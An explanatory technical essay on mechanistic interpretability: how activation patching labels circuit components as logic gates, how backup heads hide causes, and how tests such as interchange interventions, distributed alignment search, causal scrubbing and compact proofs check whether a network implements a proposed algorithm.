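They claim that any circuit can be decomposed into AND, OR and ADDER gates. They built all three in a toy transformer like the one Conmy and colleagues used, with x as the sum of the two heads' outputs. The AND gate was ReLU(x − 1), the same function that h2 computes in the two-neuron XOR network. The OR gate was 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The ADDER gate was ReLU(x), with one head contributing 1 and the other 1.5.

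To label the gates in a trained model, they search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the edges:

| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | ADDER |

Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on three tasks: the task of Wang and colleagues, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself". They searched for circuits with ACDC, a gradient method called EAP, and EdgePruning, which learns how strongly to keep each edge. For each method, they also built a combined circuit that accounted for both directions of patching.

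Researchers checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same receiver, repeating this 30 times per receiver on the task with the two names. They measured the change in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, as we would expect if a single missing input disables the gate. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a considerably larger effect than removing one.

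Part of this result follows from how the edges are labeled. An edge gets the OR label only if it was found unimportant under noising, so we would expect removing it to have little effect. The comparison of one and two AND edges is more informative because the labeling procedure never tested those edges together.

Chen and colleagues measured a circuit's completeness by removing it from the model and checking how badly the model then performed. By this measure, the combined circuits were more complete than circuits found by noising alone. This is a weaker standard than that of Wang and colleagues. Removing one input of an AND gate is enough to disable it, so a circuit that contains only that input counts as complete, even though it omits the other. A circuit can also do well on this measure by including parts that many tasks need. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the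 Hydra*, found this in circuits that a gradient method identified in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. On four of five tasks, removing these circuits disabled the intended task about as well as removing circuits found by the best methods. On three of the five, however, it damaged other tasks more, on average, than the intended one.

The combined search also gave more stable results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For EdgePruning circuits with 1,000 edges on the two-name task, pairs found by noising alone disagreed on about 90 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. The difference was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. This fits their account, since ACDC and EdgePruning pick one OR input more or less arbitrarily, while EAP consistently misses both.

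Other evidence supports the link between redundancy and unstable circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the words were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits contained different edges, but edges that appeared only in circuits for rare or common words also worked on words of other frequencies. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that when several routes can do the same work, a search that deletes edges one by one keeps only some of them, and small differences in the input can change which ones remain.

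### Backups and different functions

Chen and colleagues then compared their gates with the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to heads in GPT-2 small. In the circuits ACDC found, AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. For example, a Name Mover received AND edges from one head that signals a repeated name and another that steers attention away from it. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role. One head that steers attention away from the repeated name received OR edges from several heads that detect repetition, any of which could presumably supply the signal.

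This is the most interesting result of the study, because the labels came from patching, while the roles came from earlier research that didn't use the labels. But it covers only one task and one search method, and components with the same role don't always form an OR gate. For example, the three Name Movers all copy names, but they feed the output through an ADDER gate.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior, between the combined circuits and those found by noising. They acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that their method is superior, and they describe its contribution as mainly theoretical. The exception was EAP, whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful. This too fits their account, since a faithful circuit needs at least one input from every OR gate, and EAP with noising finds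 none.

### What the labels depend on

Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs turns an AND label into an OR label. For example, neuron h2 outputs 1 only when a and b are both 1. With (1,1) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, noising either edge into h2 changes its output from 1 to 0, while denoising one edge leaves it at 0, so the label is AND. After the swap, noising one edge leaves h2 at 0, while denoising one edge in the run on (1,1) changes it from 1 to 0, so the label is OR, even though the weights are the same. This is De Morgan's law again, since swapping the clean and corrupted inputs has the same effect on the label as swapping 0 and 1.

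Some tasks make one choice of clean input more natural. In the task with the two names, the clean sentence has a correct answer, while the corrupted one introduces an unrelated name and leaves the answer open. But in the agreement task, "girls" leads to "themselves" and "girl" leads to "herself", and either word could serve as the clean input. The label AND therefore means that both clean signals are needed for the clean behavior, which by itself doesn't show that the receiver computes AND.

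The labels also depend on how large an effect must be before a search keeps an edge. Suppose a receiver outputs 0 with both senders corrupted, 1 with both clean, and p with only one of them clean. Noising one sender changes the output by 1 − p, and denoising one changes it by p. Two thresholds then give different labels to the same receiver:

| p | Effect of noising one | Effect of denoising one | Label with a threshold of 0.3 | Label with a threshold of 0.1 |
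|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | AND | AND |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | AND | ADDER |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ADDER | ADDER |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | OR | ADDER |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | OR | OR |

With a threshold of 0.6, both searches would miss the receiver with p = 0.5. The value of p can also depend on the strength of the signals. For the hypothetical car detector ReLU(a + b − 0.8), p is 0 when the wheel and window signals are each 0.5, so the neuron looks like an AND. If both signals are 3, the neuron outputs 2.2 with one signal and 5.2 with both, so p is about 0.42 and the neuron looks nearly like an ADDER.

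Chen and colleagues recognized part of this problem. If the denoising search keeps far fewer edges than the noising search, many ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND, and the reverse imbalance creates false ORs. They had both searches keep about the same number of edges because their measures of mislabeling were acceptably low when the two numbers were close. However, equal numbers don't guarantee correct labels.

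Even with equal numbers, ACDC mislabels one input of a two-input AND gate. Its noising search finds both inputs, but its denoising search finds only one, just as noising finds only one input of an OR gate. One input therefore appears in both circuits. Under the labeling rule, that input's edge gets the label ADDER, and only the other gets the label AND.

The proportions of the three gates differ widely between search methods. In GPT-2 small, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges and few AND or OR edges. EAP found few OR edges. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning scores each edge separately. If an AND gate with two inputs contributes 0.8 to the output, each edge is credited with only 0.4, so the method is more likely to delete it. The counts are therefore better evidence of how the search methods behave than of how many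 gates of each kind GPT-2 contains.

The scheme has no label for XOR. If the clean inputs are (1,1) and the corrupted inputs are (0,0), patching either input of an XOR changes its output, whether the patched-in value is clean or corrupted, so both edges are labeled ADDER. If only one input differs between the two runs, both searches find that edge, and it is also labeled ADDER because the definition allows an ADDER with a single sender. Removing two edges could expose the mistake, because the second removal undoes the effect of the first in an XOR. But Chen and colleagues summarized those removals as distributions over many receivers, where a few XORs would be hard to notice.

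Interventions can work better on an XOR that a network builds in stages. In the two-neuron network, with (1,1) as the clean input, patching single edges and measuring y labels h2 as AND and both h1 and the output as ADDER. These labels are accurate and avoid the mistake of calling h1 an OR gate. But they leave out the weight of −2 on h2. If that weight were −1, the network would compute OR, and the same three labels would still fit.

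### Backup heads and hidden causes

The clearest sign of redundancy in GPT-2 small came from removing the heads that seemed most important. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the difference between the two names' scores fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Movers. They suggested that the backups arose because training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Later researchers named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect.

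Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main head and its backup as the inputs of an OR gate, since either is enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes a true OR from preemption and argues that backup heads are a case of preemption. He uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together and either alone would have broken the bottle, the outcome is overdetermined, and this is a true OR. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken it.

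Patching in both directions finds the inputs of a true OR but can miss a backup, so the difference between the two matters. Suppose a signal s is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A main component m copies s, a backup b computes ReLU(s − m), and the output is y = m + b.

| Intervention | m | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
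| Noise m and hold b at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise m | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising finds neither m nor b. Denoising finds m but not b. The backup, b, is idle in the clean run, so patching in its clean activation restores nothing. The method of Chen and colleagues would label m as an input to an OR gate but never find the other input. Noising m while holding b at its clean value shows how much m contributes, but a researcher has to know which component to hold.

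Real backups usually make up for only part of the loss when the main component is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 percent from the study that named the Hydra effect. The remaining 30 percent is usually enough to reveal the main component, which is why Mueller expects ordinary removal experiments to find it and miss the backup. If the backup compensated perfectly, they would miss both.

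Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold other components at their clean values in this way, averaging over many choices of which to hold because the backups are rarely known in advance. On the task with the two names, the Backup Name Movers had an effect of 0.74 in the ordinary test, and the Name Movers only 0.14. With other components held fixed, the backups' effect fell to 0.60 and the Name Movers' rose to 1.16. The backups' effect of 0.74 also shows that they aren't idle in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues had noticed that four of the eight backups behaved much like Name Movers even before the removal. These heads seem to fall between the idle backup in the table and an equal partner in an OR gate.

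Holding components fixed was less useful as a general search method. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held every eligible component fixed, the resulting circuits scored worse on all their measures in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to their task but less faithful. Testing components in groups helped more consistently. In all three models, their search, which starts with large groups and gradually shrinks them, did better than one that tested single components throughout. Patching m and b together in the table would likewise reveal an effect that neither shows alone, provided that b stays at 0.

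Mueller also warns that A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. The two-neuron XOR network has the same structure. Changing the input from (0,0) to (1,1) changes h1, and changing h1 alone would change the output, but h2 cancels the effect. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can therefore miss the steps that produced an important intermediate signal. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local effects in a circuit and testing components both by removing them and by activating them where they are normally inactive.

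It isn't clear how often such hidden causes occur. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each remains visible. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since ADDER gates contributed far more to GPT-2's output than AND or OR gates did. Some circuits may also have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that represent whether something is alive. It then removed each model's circuit and searched the remaining edges, but found almost nothing that could do the task. Both searches used the same gradient-based method, so the second could have missed a backup that this method is poor at detecting.

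## What must be shown before a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm?

Patching can show that a neuron combines its inputs like an AND, but a set of gate labels doesn't determine an algorithm. Changing one weight turns the two-neuron XOR network into an OR network without changing any of its three labels. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, researchers have to state which activations represent which of the algorithm's variables, and then test that mapping. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report growing calls for falsifiable and reproducible interpretability claims. The available tests differ greatly in how many wrong accounts they rule out.

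### Matching outputs

The weakest requirement is that the algorithm and the network give the same output for every input. This rules out only algorithms that compute a different function. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report the parity of the bits so far. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the parity in each network. To test a set, they copied its activations from one run into another. The set passed if, more than 90 percent of the time, the second run continued as if the network had read the first run's bits. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

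He and colleagues also built two noisy networks that a researcher can't tell apart with any number of input-output tests, because both give each answer with the same probability. In one, four parity units feed into each other. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before. Recording a single unit inside the network lets the researcher tell them apart, with odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

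### Matching the steps in between

A stronger requirement covers the intermediate values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a mapping consistent if two ways of getting each variable's value always agree:

1. Let the network compute its next activation, then translate that activation into a value of the variable.
2. Translate the earlier activations first, then let the algorithm compute the variable from them.

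Suppose we map h1 in the two-neuron XOR network to a OR b, with 0 as false and 1 or 2 as true. We map h2 to a AND b, and count the output y as 1 if it is above 0.5. The mapped values then match those of the XOR algorithm on all four inputs. Mapping h1 to the input a would fail, because h1 is 1 on both (0,1) and (1,0), while a is 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

How much this proves depends on which activations the test includes. On the four inputs, (h1, h2) is only ever (0,0), (1,0) or (2,1). The mapping would fail if it had to work for any two numbers, with everything above 0.5 counting as true. For example, if h1 is 5 and h2 is 1, both variables are true, so the algorithm gives 0, but y is 3.

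A network's values can also match an algorithm's in neurons that don't affect the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second. The network doesn't use the first or third neuron to produce its output, even though they always hold the values needed by an algorithm that adds i and j, then adds k, and the output always equals the sum of those two values.

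### Swapping intermediate values

Geiger and colleagues test such a proposal with interchange interventions, which apply the same patch to the network and the algorithm. With (1,2,3) as the base input and (4,5,6) as the source, replacing the base's i + j, which is 3, with the source's 9 changes the algorithm's answer from 6 to 12. The proposal fails because changing the network's first hidden neuron from 3 to 9 leaves its output at 6.

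Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, X one of its variables and Z the activations mapped to X. Write N(b; Z←s) for the network's output on base b after Z takes the value it has on source s, and A(b; X←s) for the algorithm's output after the same change to X. If there are n possible inputs, then

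IIA(X) = (number of pairs (b, s) for which N(b; Z←s) = A(b; X←s)) / n²

The mapping must also translate the network's output into the algorithm's terms, for example by counting any value above 0.5 as 1. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. Evidence beyond accuracy comes from pairs of different inputs. The same comparison can serve as a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would, so that they acquire the algorithm's structure during training and researchers don't have to search for it afterwards.

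### The swap test on the XOR network

For the two-neuron XOR network, the proposed algorithm is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), with h1 mapped to the OR and h2 to the AND. Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Since y = h1 − 2·h2, a swap's result depends only on the two hidden values it leaves behind. There are six combinations, and each arises equally often whether we swap h1 or h2:

| h1 | h2 | Swaps (of 16) | Network's y | OR and not AND | Count, minus twice the AND |
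|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we count y as 1 when it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise, the network agrees with the algorithm on every row, so IIA is 1 for both variables. If we instead read y as a number, the network gives 2, −2 or −1 where the algorithm gives 1 or 0 in six of the 16 swaps, so IIA falls to 0.625.

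Even 0.625 overstates the agreement, because many swaps replace a value with an identical one. Ten of the 16 swaps of h2 do this, and all ten agree, while the six that change h2 all give the wrong number. For h1, six swaps leave the value unchanged, and four of the other ten agree.

The rival account is "count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are". It maps h1 to the count and matches the network's numerical output on every row. With the cut at 0.5, it also has an IIA of 1, so that version of the test doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

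Which version to use depends on what happens to y next. If y feeds into a threshold unit, then −2, −1 and 0 all have the same effect, and calling h1 an OR loses nothing. If y passes through a ReLU, the negative values become 0 but the 2 remains, and IIA is 13/16. If a later layer adds y to other signals, all the differences matter.

The test can also reject algorithms, even with the cut. The formula (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b) fails the test because the hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was on. On the base input (0,0), taking the value of a AND NOT b from the source input (1,0) should turn the output on, and taking it from (0,1) should leave the output off, but both swaps always produce the same output.

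A perfect score on four binary inputs is weak evidence about the intermediate values. The 16 swaps test only six combinations, and with the cut, each combination provides one bit. Three of the six also occur in ordinary runs, so if the outputs already match, the swaps add only three bits. An account with random predictions for the other three combinations would pass one time in eight.

### Swapping several values at once

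Changing one variable at a time can miss a wrong label. Suppose a network contains five copies of an XOR circuit and outputs the majority value. Someone labels four copies correctly but labels the fifth as an AND. In ordinary runs, the four XORs in the proposed algorithm outvote the AND, so its output matches the network's. Replacing any one copy's value leaves at least three correctly labeled copies unchanged, so the network and the proposed algorithm still agree, and IIA is 1 for all five variables.

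Swapping two copies at once exposes the mistake. Take (1,1) as the base and (0,1) as the source, and swap two of the correctly labeled copies. The network's votes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it outputs 0. In the proposed algorithm, the fifth vote is 1 AND 1, which is 1, so the majority is 1.

This problem doesn't arise in the two-neuron XOR network, because swapping both hidden neurons can't produce any combination missing from the table. In large networks, backups and duplicates make it a practical concern.

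IIA compares only final outputs, so an algorithm can also pass with steps that the network lacks, as long as those steps never affect the answer. Testing for a consistent mapping complements IIA because it would catch such a step if the mapping requires the network to have activations for that step.

### Searching for the mapping

The examples so far give each variable its own neuron, but trained networks often spread a variable over many. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what can go wrong with a small network that computes AND:

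- h1 = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h2 = 0.34a + 0.94b
- the output is 1 if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above 0

The sum is 0.08 on (1,1) and negative on the other three inputs, so the network computes AND. The proposed algorithm copies a, copies b, then takes their AND. Suppose h1 stands for the copy of a. With (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source, swapping the copy of a in the algorithm turns the output on. Swapping h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output stays off.

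The mapping is wrong, not the algorithm. The hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the weighted sum 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 recovers a. Swapping the activations along this direction gives 0.08, and the output turns on as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically:

1. It rotates a layer's activations into a new set of coordinates.
2. For a given base and source, it replaces some of the new coordinates with the source's values, rotates everything back and runs the rest of the network.
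3. It compares the result with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights don't change.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network that receives four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The last step is an XOR with its output flipped, since two truth values are equal exactly when their XOR is 0. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found directions for "w = x" and "y = z" with an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron mapping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. They then tried to split the activations for "w = x" further to recover which object w was, but the IIA was 0.51, about chance, so these activations encoded whether w and x were equal but not which objects they were.

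The result was different for a second task, in which a language model called BERT judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Negation reverses the answer, so this is again an XOR, here of the relation between the words and the presence of "not". DAS found a perfect mapping for both variables in layer 9. But the activations for the relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so they stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them.

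In the XOR network, for example, we can map the variable a XOR b to the two inputs together. Replacing both inputs with the source's inputs then makes the network output the source's XOR, as the algorithm requires. IIA is therefore 1, even though the network hasn't computed anything at that point. So a perfect score may show only that the swapped activations contain enough information to compute the variable later.

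The scores should also be discounted somewhat, because they are the best of three attempts and come from the same data that Geiger and colleagues used to fit the rotations. As a control, they ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. DAS can find directions that steer the output to some extent when it has enough random activity to search through.

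Later work applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats any claim about Alpaca's algorithm as relative to a mapping. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the mapping between Boolean variables and Alpaca's activations remained faithful when the inputs and the context varied. This is evidence that the search did not merely fit one set of prompts.

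### Directions that work only when someone swaps them

DAS has another weakness, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. A swap can activate a route that is dormant in ordinary runs. Consider a network with a single input x, which is 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons:

- w = x, which the output uses
- u = x, which the output ignores
- v = 0 on every input

The output is w + 2v. This time we swap only along the diagonal direction, in which u and v rise together. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. With base and source reversed, (u, v) moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Both results are what we would expect if this direction carried x to the output, so IIA is 1, even though neither u nor v has any effect in ordinary runs.

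According to Méloux and colleagues, the developers of DAS replied, among other things, that such an explanation still predicts the network's responses and allows people to control them. That is reasonable if control is the goal. But a claim about implementing an algorithm is usually about how the network computes its answer when nobody intervenes, and the direction doesn't show this.

### Causal scrubbing

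Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An account of a network implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at certain places in it. Researchers replace the activations there with ones from interchangeable inputs and check whether the network still performs as well. Because they make only the replacements that shouldn't matter if the account is right, they avoid many artificial combinations of activations. Redwood applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

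If h1 matters only as an OR, its values on (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) should be interchangeable. But giving h1 its (0,1) value on the input (1,1) changes y from 0 to −1, and giving it its (1,1) value on the input (0,1) changes y from 1 to 2. The cut at 0.5 hides both changes, as it did in the swap test. The counting account allows swaps only between (0,1) and (1,0). Since h1 has the same value on both, y does not change and the account passes exactly.

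The choice of measure also matters. Suppose that, for each input with at least one 1, we replace h1 with its value on a randomly chosen one of the three such inputs. The average of y over all four inputs is still 0.5, because the increases and decreases cancel, but the average squared error on individual inputs rises from 0 to 1/3. The OR account therefore passes if we compare average outputs but fails if we compare outputs input by input.

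Causal scrubbing can show that an account of a circuit leaves out something important. It is stricter than a simple swap test when an activation feeds several later steps, because each step can receive a different replacement, which tests whether the account correctly separates the routes. But it is more lenient toward an account that treats every input as different at every neuron. Such an account explains nothing, yet it passes automatically because it allows no real replacements.

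### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Vagueness in an explanation is easier to spot when someone has to build a circuit from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, studied curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. They worked out from the weights how these neurons combine simpler features, then wrote a new set of weights by hand based on the same ideas.

On the XOR network, this exercise exposes the problem with calling h1 an OR gate. Someone who builds h1 as a true OR gate also has to change the weight on h2, so their circuit uses different arithmetic from the original. They can keep every weight if they build h1 as a counter instead.

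A rebuilt circuit that works shows that its algorithm can do the task, but the original may use a different one. For example, the XOR network with g1 and g2 would be a poor model of the one with h1 and h2. To be convincing, the rebuilt circuit has to match the original's intermediate activations, or at least work when it replaces the original inside the larger network.

Hand-built networks are also useful for checking the tests themselves. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that matching a proposed algorithm to a network is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements it. They test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it, by generating variants of each network that differ only in parts that don't affect the behavior under study. If the two networks share an algorithm,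 one network's hidden activations should be about as similar to those of the other's variants as to those of its own.

To calibrate the method, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They coded each algorithm as a transformer and made 100 variants of it, all at least 96 percent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the method could separate sorting from counting where accuracy could not.

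They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with the two names. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. A high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm, and generating variants requires knowing which parts of the network are irrelevant.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An account can be tested further on inputs that weren't used to find it. The two XOR networks agree on all four binary inputs, but on (0.5, 0.5) the one with h1 and h2 outputs 1, and the one with g1 and g2 outputs 0. XOR's truth table doesn't cover this input. "Count the inputs" suggests an output of 1, because the two halves add up to 1, and this is correct for the network with h1 and h2.

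Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit passed a test of this kind when they used it to predict mistakes on very long lists. Failing such a test is less decisive, because an account of the XOR network can be wrong about an input of 0.5 and still be correct for every input that matters, if the network only ever receives 0s and 1s.

### Proofs from an explanation

A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. For the XOR network, the counting account leads to a short one:

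1. The output depends only on the total t = a + b. It is 0 when t is negative, t when t is between 0 and 1, and 2 − t when t is above 1.
2. If a and b are each less than 0.25 away from 0 or 1, then t is less than 0.5 away from 0, 1 or 2.
3. Near a total of 1, the output is above 0.5. Near a total of 0 or 2, it is below 0.5.

With the cutoff at 0.5, the network therefore computes XOR correctly for every input with that much noise. Because there are infinitely many such inputs, testing a finite number of them could not establish this without some knowledge of how the network behaves between the tested inputs.

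Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote computer-checked proofs of minimum accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Running a model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is long. An explanation of how the model works can shorten it by showing that the model behaves similarly across whole groups of inputs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave guarantees closer to its actual accuracy.

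This approach turns a vague question about understanding into two measurable quantities, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the many small ways in which a trained network's weights deviate from any simple description of them. The proof must cover the case where these deviations combine in the worst possible way. In a large network with many layers, the resulting margin of error can grow until the guarantee is useless.

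A proof also guarantees only the performance stated in it. The argument about the XOR network relies on how y varies with the total, so it confirms that part of the account, but someone could prove the same guarantee from a different description of the same weights.

### What a finite number of tests can establish

Researchers can't test a language model on every possible prompt and usually can't prove claims about it, so they have to rely on samples. He et al. worked out which claims a sample of interventions can settle and how large the sample must be. They require a certificate, a procedure that has at most a 5 percent chance of asserting a claim if the claim is false, whatever the network's internal structure.

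He and colleagues show that different claims about circuit size require different evidence. A set of components suffices if swapping its activations between two runs makes the network give the other run's answer more often than some threshold, such as 90 percent of the time. To establish that at most three heads suffice, a sample only has to show that one set of three passes the threshold, no matter how many other sets exist. He and colleagues call that set a witness. Establishing that no smaller set suffices requires evidence against every single head and every pair.

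The first kind of claim takes more interventions to establish when the witness is closer to the threshold. He and colleagues proved that a certificate needs at least log(1/α)/D interventions on average, where α is the allowed error rate and D measures how much one intervention reveals. With a 5 percent error rate and a 90 percent threshold, this bound is about 180 interventions for a witness that succeeds 95 percent of the time and about 5,200 for one that succeeds 91 percent of the time. Near the threshold, halving the gap requires about four times as many interventions.

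Simply measuring a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts gives no such protection. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, the usual method still wrongly passed a set 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. One reason is that the method picks the best result from many candidates, and that result has probably benefited from luck.

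He and colleagues then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each. Before each test, they recorded the claim and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads suffices, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions. Ruling out each head in a model individually took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

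In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower bounds matched, giving the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling a country's capital, that size was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both the smaller and the larger model from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9 percent accurate. Exact results like these are rare. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20 percent of the edges from two published circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

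The certified claims also cover less than a whole algorithm. On the task with the two names, He et al. found that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small, whereas the circuit Wang et al. described has 26. The results don't conflict, because He et al. swapped the outputs of heads at the last token, after earlier heads had already worked out which name appears twice. Three heads are enough to carry the answer to the output, but the model needs the rest of the circuit to find it. To certify the whole algorithm, researchers would need a mapping and a similar test for each of its intermediate variables.

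## Can one trained network fit several algorithms equally well?

The two-neuron XOR network, with its output thresholded at 0.5, passes the swap test under two accounts, one that combines an OR with an AND and another that counts inputs. That network was built by hand, so it can't show how common this is in trained networks. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks small enough for a program to check huge numbers of candidate explanations, and very few of the networks had exactly one explanation that fit. They call two explanations of the same behavior incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is placed in different neurons.

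### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies on a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that does the task, then work out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", they first choose an algorithm, then look for neurons that hold its variables.

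Their where-then-what search had three steps:

1. List every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, and run each as a network of its own. A set that always gives the right answer is a perfect circuit.
2. Go through each perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, find every way to cut its activations into low (0) and high (1) that makes it a logic gate acting on the previous layer's values.
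3. Count each combination of gates that yields XOR as one interpretation.

The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

The what-then-where search started with two XOR formulas and tested the intermediate values of each against every possible group of neurons. A match counted if it passed every swap, giving an IIA of 1. Removing any match that another already covered left 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

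The where-then-what search can be done by hand on the two-neuron XOR network. There is only one perfect circuit, because removing any connection breaks XOR. Neuron h2 can only be an AND. Neuron h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it could be an OR or an AND, depending on where the cut between off and on is placed. If both neurons were ANDs, the output neuron would receive the same values for (0,0) and (0,1), which need different answers, so h1 must be an OR. The output neuron then has to give 1 when only h1 is on, and 0 when both or neither are on. It never receives h2 on with h1 off, so its gate could be "h1 AND NOT h2" or "h1 XOR h2", and the search would report both interpretations.

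### How many are really different?

Near-duplicate interpretations inflate the larger counts. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues examine a second XOR network with the same layout, which has 59 perfect circuits, and list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in how the output gate treats a pair of values it never receives.

The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. Interpretations in the same group assign each neuron the same value, 0 or 1, on each of the four inputs. The groups differ because the hidden neurons, like h1, have at least three levels of activity, and the interpretations divide those levels into 0 and 1 at different points. If the same is true of the first network's circuits, 535.8 greatly overstates the variety of explanations.

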